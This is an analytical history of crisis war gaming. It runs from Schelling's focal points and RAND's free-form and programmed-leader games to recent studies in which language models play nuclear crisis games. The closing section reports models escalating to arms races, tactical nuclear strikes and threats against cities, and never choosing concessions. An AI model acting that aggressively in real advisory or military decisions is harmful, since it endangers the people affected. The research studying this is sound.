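One equilibrium treats the two players alike. A says heads three times in five, B says heads two times in five, and neither can gain by changing their own mix. They match only 48 percent of the time, and each wins $1.20 on average. A theorist who had only the payoff table might recommend this equilibrium.

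Schelling gave the problem to 22 people playing A and 22 playing B. Sixteen of the As and fifteen of the Bs said heads. Against those Bs, an A wins an average of $2.05 by saying heads and 64 cents by saying tails. Against those As, a B wins an average of $1.45 by saying heads and 82 cents by saying tails in hope of the larger prize. Random pairs of respondents match about 58 percent of the time, and the As average $1.66 and the Bs $1.25. Even the Bs, most of whom gave way, do better than in the even-handed mix.

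People presumably settled on heads because it comes first in the phrase "heads or tails", and because they expected others to notice this too. These expectations decide who gets the $3, but they don't appear in the payoffs. Game theorists now call such an obvious choice a focal point. Schelling thought that nobody could deduce from the mathematics which choices people will find obvious, any more than they could prove by deduction that a joke is funny, so somebody has to ask people or watch them play.

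Richard Zeckhauser, who took Schelling's course as a student at Harvard, remembered the lesson as a problem about two people who have to meet on campus after their arrangements have broken down. Schelling applied it to limited war. Two enemies who cannot negotiate may both stop at a river or a border. Each can also expect the other to recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit, whereas "only a few small ones near the front" is too open to interpretation.

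*Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, a 1964 essay in the magazine *Dissent*, attacked these experiments as well as Kahn's use of data. It objected that Schelling's subjects, who had often agreed on how to divide a prize without communicating, came from much the same culture, which made agreement likelier than it would be between real opponents. This is a good objection to applying his percentages to Washington and Moscow, but it does not affect his point about the table. If anything, it strengthens the case for observing people, since what seems obvious may differ from one country to another. But it is also a problem for crisis games, because Americans usually played the Soviet Union, and a Red team that understood a Blue team's signal may have shown only that Americans understand one another.

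### The verdict of 1980

In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling wrote that he had hoped game theory would be redirected towards applications in economics, politics, law and other fields, and added "I now think mistakenly". With a few exceptions, such as Howard Raiffa and Martin Shubik, game theorists had stayed at the mathematical frontier. Journals for policy-makers had picked up little beyond jargon such as "payoffs". One editor made him remove several two-by-two tables from an article on arms control, in case they intimidated readers.

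Schelling was most pleased by the response to his book from John Strachey, a Marxist economist in the 1930s and later a British defence minister. Strachey told him enthusiastically how much the book had done for his thinking. Schelling tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had made the difference, but it was none of them. Until he read the book, Strachey had not understood that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum. He had assumed that enemies might have some common interests, but that these could be separated from the conflict.

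Schelling was disappointed by the problems that theorists chose to work on, which is little evidence about whether the theory could have been useful. He had more effect on the theorists than the preface suggests. Myerson (2009), himself a game theorist, writes that Schelling greatly influenced the development of game theory's methods, although Schelling approached the theory as an outsider or critic and taught by examples rather than general theorems.

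Theorists did turn one of Schelling's ideas, his account of brinkmanship, into numbers. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would ruin the country that made it. Schelling's solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose that Red values some gain at 10 and a nuclear war at −100, and Blue takes a step that creates a probability q of a war that neither side intends. If Red persists, it can expect 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is negative once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. A risk above that level should make Red give way, even though Blue would never start a war on purpose.

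Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a model of this kind for the Cuban missile crisis, and their numbers suggest that the two countries came very close to the brink. Like Dalkey's, such numbers depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses. They also depend on whether Red perceives the risk that Blue believes it is creating.

In 2014 the economist Alexander Field judged game theory more harshly than Schelling had, arguing that it "offers little guidance, normatively or predictively" about behaviour in a world of potential conflict. In his view, consistently applying the theory's usual assumptions about self-interested players leads to von Neumann's expectation of a devastating war between nuclear powers, which did not happen. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replied that Field had attributed to von Neumann a view of the superpowers that had no basis in fact, and had drawn from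 it policy advice that it did not contain. Zagare also thought Schelling's explanation of the peace was wrong.

A numerical example illustrates the dispute. Suppose each government values a successful surprise attack at 4, peace at 3, a war in which both attack at 1, and being attacked without replying at 0. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, so game theory predicts war. If each government instead values peace at 4 and a successful surprise attack at 3, peace becomes an equilibrium, but so does a war in which both attack. A government that thinks the other side will hold back with probability p expects 4p from holding back and 1 + 2p from attacking, so it should hold back only if p is above one half.

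The absence of a nuclear war is evidence against the first set of payoffs but not against the method, so Field's argument goes too far if it rests on von Neumann's prediction. However, his complaint about guidance has some merit for the second set, because the theory then allows both peace and war. As with heads and tails, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

### From RAND to MIT and the Pentagon

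Schelling's interest in what people would understand led him to the free-form game. Bloomfield's nine games for senior participants at MIT ran from 1958 to about the end of 1964.

William Jones, a RAND analyst who worked on such games for about thirty years, wrote in 1985 that Schelling had first developed free-form gaming at RAND in the mid-1950s, with a little help from Jones. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that RAND's Social Science Division had planned its own game by 1954. Jones's account makes more sense for Schelling's later crisis games. He recalled that the war games of the time neglected politics and that earlier political games neglected military forces. Schelling's crisis games combined the two, and those were the games the Pentagon adopted.

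In August 1961, nine days after East Germany began to close the border in Berlin, the Pentagon official Paul Nitze invited senior colleagues to play a crisis game. In *Proposed Game on the Berlin Situation*, Nitze (1961) explained that RAND would prepare the game and that Red and Blue would have four members each, drawn from the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department. The proposed participants included McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Henry Kissinger. Because a leak could be very damaging, the weekend had a cover name in the invitation, "Conference on NATO Long Range Planning".

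According to a description attached to the memorandum, the design came from a game that Bloomfield, Max Millikan and Schelling had developed at MIT and Harvard in 1960 for an imaginary crisis in the Middle East. RAND had modified it and tried it out on Berlin. The teams in 1961 were to look for the best strategies consistent with each side's objectives, so that the game would explore what each side could do. They were not to imitate a real government, as the Soviet team had in the social scientists' game.

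Each team had to write down a strategy: its immediate moves, the replies it expected and what it would do after each reply. Game theorists use "strategy" in almost the same way, for a plan that covers every contingency. Red and Blue wrote their strategies at the same time. The referees then combined the two plans, added the actions of other countries and some accidents, and moved the scenario forward to a later point. They gave each team a separate account, because each would have different intelligence. After four such sessions in two days, the teams read all of each other's papers, judged the likely outcome separately and met to discuss the game.

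The game thus had the form of a game-theory problem without the payoffs, and the players supplied whatever a payoff table would have left out. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961), officials played from 8 to 11 September and again from 29 September to 1 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already had their own war-games group, and the Pentagon later ran many more crisis games, including several on Vietnam.

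One participant in the government's games of the early 1960s told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to bring the players to the brink of nuclear war. But they rarely came near to using nuclear weapons, even though the referees fed both teams misinformation to provoke them. He attributed this to the caution of senior officials, who assumed that the Soviet leaders were cautious too.

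Schelling had learned more from the details of the games. Speed often mattered more than size. If a platoon could not reach a confrontation within twenty-four hours, the team needed a company, and if the company could not get there within seventy-two hours, it needed something larger still. In another game, American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that fixed in advance what the allies would do at each of three stages of a crisis. After two and a half days, everyone agreed that the procedure had shifted their arguments from what to do next to which stage they were in, though they argued on the same grounds as before. An analyst might have worked this out without a game, but the allies had adopted the procedure without noticing this.

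### The hotline

RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research* makes the grander claim that the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow "arose from a RAND game in 1961". The dates do not support this. Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines* traces the idea back to 1958. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link*, a draft memorandum of 17 April 1961, discussed a line between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as one proposal for averting accidental war, almost five months before the officials' first Berlin game.

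RAND staff had tried out the Berlin game by August 1961, and an earlier trial may have reminded somebody of the problem. Schelling's connection to it is better documented. Early in 1961 he headed a government committee on the risk of war by accident, miscalculation or surprise, and he was amazed to learn that the White House had no direct, secure link to the Kremlin.

The games did not persuade the president either, at least not quickly. Realtime 1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev* records a news conference on 23 July 1962 at which a reporter asked Kennedy whether he planned such a line. He said he had not done that, and that the problem was a difference of viewpoint rather than communications. The Cuban missile crisis came three months later. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It was a teletype link,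 although RAND Europe's account describes a red telephone.

At most, the games may have helped convince some officials that they needed a link others had already proposed. That would still be the kind of success Schelling had in mind, because officials who had spent a weekend struggling to read each other's intentions had reason to want such a link. But no document from the games shows that they had this effect.

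### Levine, Schelling and Jones in 1964

In 1964 Schelling had to defend crisis games against criticism from Robert Levine, a colleague at RAND. Levine had played in such games himself, according to RAND's report on its European crisis games of the period. Levine, Schelling and Jones circulated a series of drafts through RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991, and RAND reissued the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (P-7719; Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

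According to A Horse of Peas (2007), a blog on crisis gaming, Levine first objected that players who spend days inside one plausible scenario may come to think it probable, because it has become more real to them than the ones they never explored. He also objected that the scenarios were "ersatz history", far removed from present events, and that the players were "ersatz people", who did not share the characteristics of those they stood in for. He thought these two faults biased a game so much that it was a poor source even of hypotheses. Finally, he worried that if a game's result could be read as a confirmed conclusion about policy, there was "a substantial chance that it will be so read", whether or not it was evidence of anything.

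Schelling replied by defining a game more narrowly than Levine had. He required at least two separate centres of decision, "neither of which is privy to the other's planning and arguing" and neither of which knows everything the other has decided. Two such groups can misread each other, bluff, make threats and fail to convey what they mean. A real misunderstanding cannot arise when one person, or one team working together, plans both sides.

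Schelling's best illustration was a drawing with a hidden face. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find, because he put it there and can't stop seeing it. He can find out only by showing the picture to somebody else. In the same way, the people who design a warning are badly placed to judge whether an enemy will recognise it as one.

Schelling returned to the argument in a 1987 essay on war games. However rigorous the analysis, he wrote, nobody can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist (2020) reads the remark as a defence of structured economic analysis. Structure does help with possibilities that an analyst has listed and then neglected. But a payoff table includes only the moves that somebody thought of, and an opponent in another room may make a move that is not in the table.

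This answers part of Levine's case. If a Red team misreads a warning that its designers thought unmistakable, one game is enough to show that intelligent people can misread it, but not how often they would or whether Soviet officials would make the same mistake as Americans playing them. The misunderstanding may also come from the game itself, as Averch and Lavin had found with teams that could not talk privately.

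Jones responded to the charge of ersatz history. He thought designers could get perfectly plausible scenarios for three or four years ahead by starting from the day's newspapers and adding only the next generation of equipment. He expected the long-running quarrels between Arabs and Israelis and between Greece and Turkey to persist. He did not claim that such games were a perfect guide to the forces a country would need, but he had less confidence in every other procedure he knew, including "re-fighting the last war".

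His reply works better for the background of a crisis than for the crisis itself, which the designer still has to invent. Bloomfield made this point in a 1984 article in *Orbis*, quoted in A Horse of Peas. He wrote that the controlling prediction in a game is the situation the designer gives the players, so that prediction is made before they sit down. Jones's own advice to referees, in his 1985 note, supports Levine's worry about plausibility. He told them to choose developments that the players would find plausible, though not necessarily the likeliest, and to leave nothing to a random draw. The course of a game run this way is therefore weak evidence of what is probable.

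The three men held similar views on what games could prove. Levine thought that game results could be used as evidence even though they were worthless as evidence. According to the description sent to the officials in 1961, such a game could neither predict outcomes nor test policies, and a single experience could not prove much. Jones wrote in 1985 that findings were "inevitably suggestive only" and needed testing against knowledge of the real world. He saw a limited use for counting results across several games on one problem, but only after checking each game's findings for relevance. He also recognized that a series of games is not an experiment, because the same players learn from one game to the next and different players make the games hard to compare.

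Levine, Schelling and Jones disagreed about whether an exercise that proves nothing is still worth running. Levine feared that it would give bad ideas false authority. Schelling expected it to produce ideas that no analyst would have had alone, and Jones considered it the least bad way to think about a crisis a few years off. Their arguments don't show how good the ideas were. Finding out would have required giving the same crisis to analysts working alone and to two opposing teams, then comparing the dangers each group noticed.

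## RAND's attempts to join models, games and expert judgement

When Olaf Helmer designed the mathematicians' Cold War Game, he wanted experts to supply its data but not to use their intuition during play. By 1959 he was defending expert intuition in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, written with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.

Helmer and Rescher argued that in an exact science, anyone can derive a prediction from a law by the same steps. Most social science, and parts of engineering and medicine, have only "quasi-laws", generalisations that usually hold but have exceptions nobody can list in advance, such as "governments avoid war with a nuclear power". To predict from such a rule, somebody has to decide whether the case at hand is an exception, and that takes more background knowledge than anyone can write down. Helmer and Rescher concluded that an expert's judgement is part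 of the evidence, and that analysts should treat the expert rather like a measuring instrument and check how accurate the expert's past predictions were.

They proposed checking experts for reliability and accuracy. Experts are reliable if the outcome they think most likely usually happens, and accurate if the events they call 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time. An expert who always gives the outcome they think most likely a 60 percent chance, and is right nine times in ten, is reliable but not accurate.

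Nobody had a track record of forecasts about nuclear war. An analyst could score the forecasts that a specialist on the Soviet Union made about harvests or Politburo appointments, but would then have to assume that the skill carried over to a war.

### Experts who never meet

Helmer still distrusted face-to-face argument among experts. In the 1951 Delphi study he ran with Norman Dalkey, seven experts, four of them economists, took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, without meeting. Between rounds, Dalkey and Helmer passed on facts and considerations that panel members raised, without naming anyone. The first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360.

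The experts may have converged because they had learned something or because they had seen what the others thought. Dalkey and Helmer admitted that they had led the panel to some extent by choosing which information to pass on. A referee in a free-form game can lead the teams in the same way by deciding what each one finds out.

Dalkey later tested Delphi on students, using questions whose answers he could look up. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate and face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. This supports Helmer's distrust of discussion, but only for questions of fact. Delphi can collect opinions about what Moscow would do, but nobody plays Moscow and can act differently from what the experts predict.

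Delphi lasted longer than either Cold War game. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it for long-range forecasts on subjects including automation, space travel and the prevention of war, and the method spread well beyond RAND.

### Dalkey's model family

Dalkey's next project combined models with other models. In his 1964 talk, he explained why one model was not enough. Analysts understood the performance of single pieces of equipment fairly well, such as the flight of a missile or the range of a radar. A large simulation could work out how thousands of them would interact, but it ran so slowly that analysts could try only a few cases, and they often could not tell whether these were close to the interesting ones. A game-theoretic model could search many more cases, but only by leaving out most of the detail.

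His answer was a model family, a set of models of the same war at different levels of detail. The most abstract, STROP, was a two-sided game that calculated the result of one pair of plans in a fraction of a second. In an early test, it took two minutes to play 160 Blue plans against 160 Red plans, about 25,000 pairs, and discard every plan that did worse than some other plan whatever the enemy did. No more than six plans ever survived on either side, and often only one did.

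STRIP, the intermediate model, took a surviving pair of plans, spread the attacks over time and across a map, and recalculated the result. Its output guided the summary that analysts would give to STRAP, the most detailed model. STRAP matched weapons to targets and allowed for flight times, losses over enemy territory and whether bombers could meet their tankers. Dalkey warned against mistaking such a simulation for reality, but it could show whether a detail missing from the simple game would change the conclusion drawn from that game.

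This procedure can catch a bad recommendation more easily than a wrongly rejected plan. In an invented example, plan A scores 6 and 4 against Red's two possible plans, and plan B scores 5 and 3, so STROP discards B. STRAP then shows that A's bombers cannot reach their tankers in time, which cuts A's scores to 4 and 2. B is now the better plan, but nobody will notice unless an analyst runs it through the detailed models too.

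When Dalkey described the models in April 1964, STRAP was ready but programmers were still writing STRIP. He expected to learn within months how well STROP's recommendations held up. Even a good result would not have tested the payoffs, because a plan can meet every tanker schedule and still be based on a wrong idea of what leaders care about. The models also had no players, so nobody could bluff or misunderstand a warning.

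### Programmed leaders

In 1979 the US Department of Defense asked for new methods of analyzing nuclear strategy because it had concluded that American analysis was often shallow. This led to the RAND Strategy Assessment Center, which began work in April 1980. Several people from the earlier arguments took part. Andrew Marshall, who had helped write the rules of the social scientists' free-form game, now directed the Pentagon office that helped sponsor the Center. William Jones, Schelling's ally in the 1964 exchange on crisis games, helped inspire the idea of an automated opponent. Robert Levine, the critic in that exchange, also contributed.

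Davis and Winnefeld (1983) explain in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* that the Center wanted to combine the strengths of war games and analytic models. Games with human teams raised issues that modellers often ignored, such as differences between the two sides, the part played by smaller countries and the influence of nuclear weapons before anyone uses them. But the games were slow, covered one scenario at a time and could not be repeated.

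The Center therefore wrote programs that could replace the teams. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a Scenario Agent for other countries. A Force Agent moved the armies and calculated the results of battles. People could still play any of the teams.

Specialists disagreed about how Soviet or American leaders would behave, so the Center planned several versions of each, called Ivans and Sams. Analysts who disliked the available Ivans could write their own. Each agent also had its own model of its opponent, which could be wrong, so Red might plan for a timid Blue and then meet a bold one. Davis and Winnefeld considered such mistakes crucial to understanding escalation. Schelling had wanted two separate teams for much the same reason, but in the Center's system an analyst had to think of the misunderstanding beforehand.

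### From an image to a program

The builders started from what they called an "image", an analyst's idea of how a particular leadership thinks. Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking*, give six steps for sharpening an image before writing any code, and illustrate the steps with a Soviet leadership called Ivan K.

| Step | For Ivan K |
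|---|---|
| Limit the scenarios | Wars that begin with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia and may spread to Europe or become nuclear |
| Write a short essay | An opportunist who dislikes nuclear war but would not shrink from one he thought inevitable |
| Fill in a checklist of temperament | Traits such as willingness to take risks and readiness to change his mind about an opponent |
| Draw decision trees | If American troops block the way in Iran, bargain for their withdrawal or attack them without nuclear weapons |
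| Fill in a table of 17 levels of conflict | Which steps up or down he might plausibly take from each level |
| State guiding principles | For example, never stop fighting while the enemy would go on fighting vigorously |

The 17 levels resemble Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that some conflicts, such as a conventional war in Europe combined with a nuclear war at sea, have no obvious rung on any ladder of this kind.

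The analyst then turned the image into many if-then rules. Under one rule, if Soviet forces alone are fighting in Southwest Asia and the United States starts sending its rapid deployment force, Ivan K takes this as warning of a conventional war with the United States there.

Other rules combined details into broader judgements. The armies' positions and losses determined the judgement of how the ground war was going. That judgement and the balance of nuclear forces determined the judgement of how the main theatre was going, and so on up to three overall judgements of the current situation, the prospects and the risks. Under one rule about Europe, Ivan K considered his goals met only if he had met them on the ground and had at least twice the enemy's nuclear strength there. If he had 0.65 times the enemy's nuclear strength or less, he rated the war as "serious losses" even if his armies had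 taken everything he wanted. These thresholds were themselves matters of judgement, like the percentages in the mathematicians' table of hydrogen-bomb losses.

Ivan K then chose a war plan and tested it in a simulated war against his own model of Blue. If the plan failed, the program tried other strategies, then other objectives, then other levels of escalation, and adopted the first plan that passed. Blue could not run a full simulation inside Red's test, because the two sides could then keep simulating each other indefinitely.

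Ivan K could also change his mind about Blue. He began by assuming that the Americans would not fight. If a conventional war broke out in Europe and he saw signs that Blue was preparing to use nuclear weapons there, he assumed instead that Blue would follow NATO's declared policy, up to an all-out nuclear attack. If more than ten days passed without such signs, he went back to assuming that Blue would not fight.

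The Ivans and Sams are the nearest precedent for language-model players, which can also start from a written description of a leader. In the Center's programs, however, explicit rules connected the description to the decision. The builders rejected a "black box" that made mysterious choices about nuclear war. They used a programming language close enough to English for a military analyst to read, and the program logged the reasons for its decisions, so a critic could find and change a value such as the 0.65.

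### What the builders said it could not do

Davis and colleagues refused to call the Ivans and Sams expert systems, the usual name for programs built from specialists' rules. They wrote that there were no real experts to consult, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower war. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any real Soviet leader, while others found him very realistic. The builders took this disagreement as a reason to have several Ivans. Davis returned to the problem in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (1988), which describes a field without acknowledged experts or experimental data.

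The builders also said that nobody could validate the models' predictions, even in principle. The models left out the personal and short-term political pressures on leaders and did not cover ordinary crises. The builders expected analysts to override some of the models' decisions and to laugh at them. They proposed more modest tests, such as whether a model usually did as well as an experienced human team and whether it considered what experienced policy-makers thought important. After watching several human games, they made the "unabashedly subjective" judgement that the prototypes captured most of the issues, partly because the human discussions of escalation had been simpler than people often assumed.

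These tests compare the program with the kind of human game it was meant to improve on. A program could pass by reproducing the habits of American players, including any mistaken ideas they shared about Moscow.

Rerunning the games did not solve this problem. The prototype's simulated leaders made no random choices, so a rerun was useful only if an assumption changed. Forty nuclear wars in fifty runs would show what followed from the Ivans, Sams and battle calculations in those runs, not that nuclear war was 80 percent likely. In the Center's early experiments, a war began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in an intercontinental nuclear exchange. Analysts had written the conditions under which each simulated leader would use nuclear weapons, so this outcome is not evidence about whether human players would do so.

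The reruns were better suited to finding which assumptions mattered. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (1989), Davis reported that writing such models rigorously could change people's basic ideas about escalation. A programmer has to state exactly when Ivan would stop fighting, so two specialists who seemed to agree may discover they had imagined different situations.

As of April 1986, nobody had used the programmed leaders in a study of a real policy question. The wider system, renamed the RAND Strategy Assessment System, did find users. Davis and Howe (1990), in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*, cover how it represented military strategy and command. Howe, Shlapak and Jones (1991), in *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, showed that they could adjust it to match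 the models and games that the Pentagon's Joint Staff already used, though a match with existing models is reassuring only if those models are sound. The Joint Staff's analysts found the system valuable for many of their assessments.

### A base of sand

Paul Davis, who had directed the Center, and Blumenthal argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that the Pentagon was spending heavily on computers, displays and networks for combat models while giving little attention to whether the models were right. It spent little on collecting evidence from past battles. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because it agreed with the senior officer's impressions.

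They gave several examples of the results. Some war games divided the map into large hexagons and averaged the terrain within each, so officers wrongly learned that armies could not cross certain regions. In 1989, when NATO needed to know the smallest force that could hold its front, analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the people presenting them did not mention the disagreement at first. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

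Better evidence would not have made the models reliable forecasters. Davis and Blumenthal noted that the raw ratio of forces had historically been unrelated to the outcome of battles. Models that allowed for terrain, preparation and training fit the record better, but analysts might not know those values before a war.

Davis and Blumenthal were writing about conventional combat, but their criticism also applies to the programmed leaders. Whether Ivan K escalated depended partly on how well Soviet forces were doing, which a combat model calculated. Even a perfect imitation of Soviet judgement would give misleading results if the combat model produced a war that could not happen.

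In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* (2010), Davis recalled that his paper with Blumenthal had drawn remarkably negative reactions from some readers and applause from others. He was still objecting to models that left out hard-to-measure factors such as leadership and morale. Leaving out a factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect, though modellers called the practice cautious. According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies past combat, many of the questions that Davis and Blumenthal raised were still open twenty-five years later.

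In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) accepted that most of the central combat models could never be adequately validated, but argued that analysts could still use them productively and needed a theory of how to do so.

Davis and Blumenthal counted war games with human players as models too, since such games also represent a system. In comments quoted in Dupuy Institute's *Paul Davis (RAND) on Bugaboos* (2019), Davis described a 2016 workshop where participants disagreed on this point, with one group treating human gaming as a kind of modelling and another as something very different. He thought the disagreement had deep roots, and pointed to the emphasis on being scientific in 1950s writings about defence modelling and systems analysis.

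Davis later tried alternating models and games. *Illustrating a Model-Game-Model Paradigm for Using Human Wargames in Analysis* (2017) describes building a simple model from theory and using it to design a game for human players in Seoul. The game confirmed much of the model but also exposed gaps, and the researchers added options and considerations that the model had lacked. Dalkey's family of models could test a plan against more detail, but it gave other people no chance to propose something the modellers had not thought of. The Seoul game did, although a single game could not show how many gaps remained.

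## Language models as players in crisis games

To build Ivan K, RAND's analysts turned a written description of a Soviet leader into if-then rules. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, lets researchers skip that step. They can describe the leader and the crisis in ordinary English and ask what the leader does next. Nobody writes rules for the model's decisions, so researchers have to watch it play to learn how it behaves, much as they would with a person.

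### Setting up a language-model player

The player starts with a briefing on who it represents, what has happened and what forces each side has. For example, a briefing in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) described one of the two rival leaders as a cunning party veteran given to dramatic gestures. A model does not remember earlier turns by itself, so the program running the game has to include them in the text it gives the model. Payne's program showed each player what the other had announced and done over the last five turns.

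Most researchers give the model a fixed menu of actions, which makes the answers easy to count and resembles a rule-bound game. Others let the model write its own moves, as in a free-form game, and someone then has to referee them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform for open-ended games in which models can also assist human players. In November 2025 the National Security Institute (2026) at George Mason University ran a game with NATO defence attachés to test whether an AI system could play the adversary.

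A model's answers vary partly at random, so the same briefing can produce different decisions. Researchers therefore run each briefing many times and report how often each decision comes up. This deals with the old complaint that nobody can repeat a free-form game, but repeated runs of one model can't substitute for games with many different players.

The US military is already interested in such systems. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts for them, including one for Thunderforge, a March 2025 planning system meant to run automated war games.

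### A comparison with 214 experts

In early 2024, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). All five escalated in some way, usually through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the results don't show whether human players would have done better.

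In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues made the first close comparison of language models with experts. They recruited 214 people from the armed forces, government, intelligence and universities, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where many Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. On the first move, teams decided how freely the crews could fire and use a new AI-guided weapon. Before the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams chose a response. There were 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

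The models played the same game separately. A single model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team, about 1,050 words per move, and then the team's decision. The researchers simulated ten teams under each of eight versions of the scenario, making 80 games per configuration.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequencies on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10, and GPT-4o, the most capable of the three, on 9. A match means only that the difference was small enough to be due to chance, which is a loose test with so few human teams. If about half the teams choose an action, a gap of roughly 18 percentage points could still count as a match.

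The count also weights every action equally, although firing on the boats matters far more than raising defence production. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire on the Chinese boats, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

The simulated discussions were poor: players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Longer discussions still led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

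Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. RAND's social scientists had relied on specialists who could act as a particular government would, and a model that makes the same choices under either description can't fill that role. The setup may partly explain the result, because one model wrote all six parts. Lamparth and colleagues left open whether simulating each player individually would help.

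They also made a historical error about RAND. Citing Emery's article on the two Cold War games, they wrote that early military efforts to replace human players with computer models led to more nuclear use, and that the assumed reason was computers' lack of empathy. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) similarly cites a 2021 study as finding more nuclear use in heavily automated games. But people played the RAND game that went nuclear, so it isn't evidence of how computers behave. It does show that people can reach nuclear war quickly under some rules, so the rules are an obvious possible cause when language models do the same.

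### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's games, published in February 2026, included nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries in the games were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number that the players could not see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

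Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games (20 of 21). This may be slightly too high, because the category covers every action worth 450 or more, and two of the options above that level are only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before anyone had used a tactical weapon. Even if all three were in separate games where nobody used a weapon later, the share would still be 17 of 21, or 81 percent.

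All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that occasionally escalated nuclear-level moves by accident raised it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the only cause. Two of the four deadline scenarios strongly encouraged a nuclear strike. A third, a race for mineral deposits, did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 or more in both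 of its games there.

People seem to respond to a known last turn too, as the results of the online game SIGNAL suggest.

One of Payne's games shows the kind of misunderstanding that Schelling thought two separate teams could reveal. On the eleventh turn of twelve, Claude was close to outright victory. In the text it generated, Claude described GPT-5.2's earlier unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game on that move.

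No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they picked 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. Payne counts this as the status quo, though for a side that has advanced it is effectively a withdrawal. But the models never gave up anything they had held before the crisis.

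### What the rules rewarded

Payne thought that training might make concessions hard for models to choose, or that the models might treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game moved territory towards the side that chose the higher-valued action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values. If one side proposed a ceasefire (−15) and the other probed the border (50), the second side gained territory in proportion to a gap of 65. Players could not see these values, but they could see how territory had changed in earlier turns.

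The rules also rewarded nuclear use. A threat against the enemy's cities was worth 850, but counted as only 350 until a player had used a tactical nuclear weapon. Territory was zero-sum, so the score left out the shared interest in avoiding a ruinous war, an interest Schelling had treated as central to deterrence.

The scenarios pushed in the same direction, since all seven described defeat or backing down as a disaster. One told the players: "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Another said that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the nation's annihilation. In one game, Claude justified threatening the enemy's cities by citing the briefing's warning that "this opportunity may not come again".

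The rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, which differed under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns.

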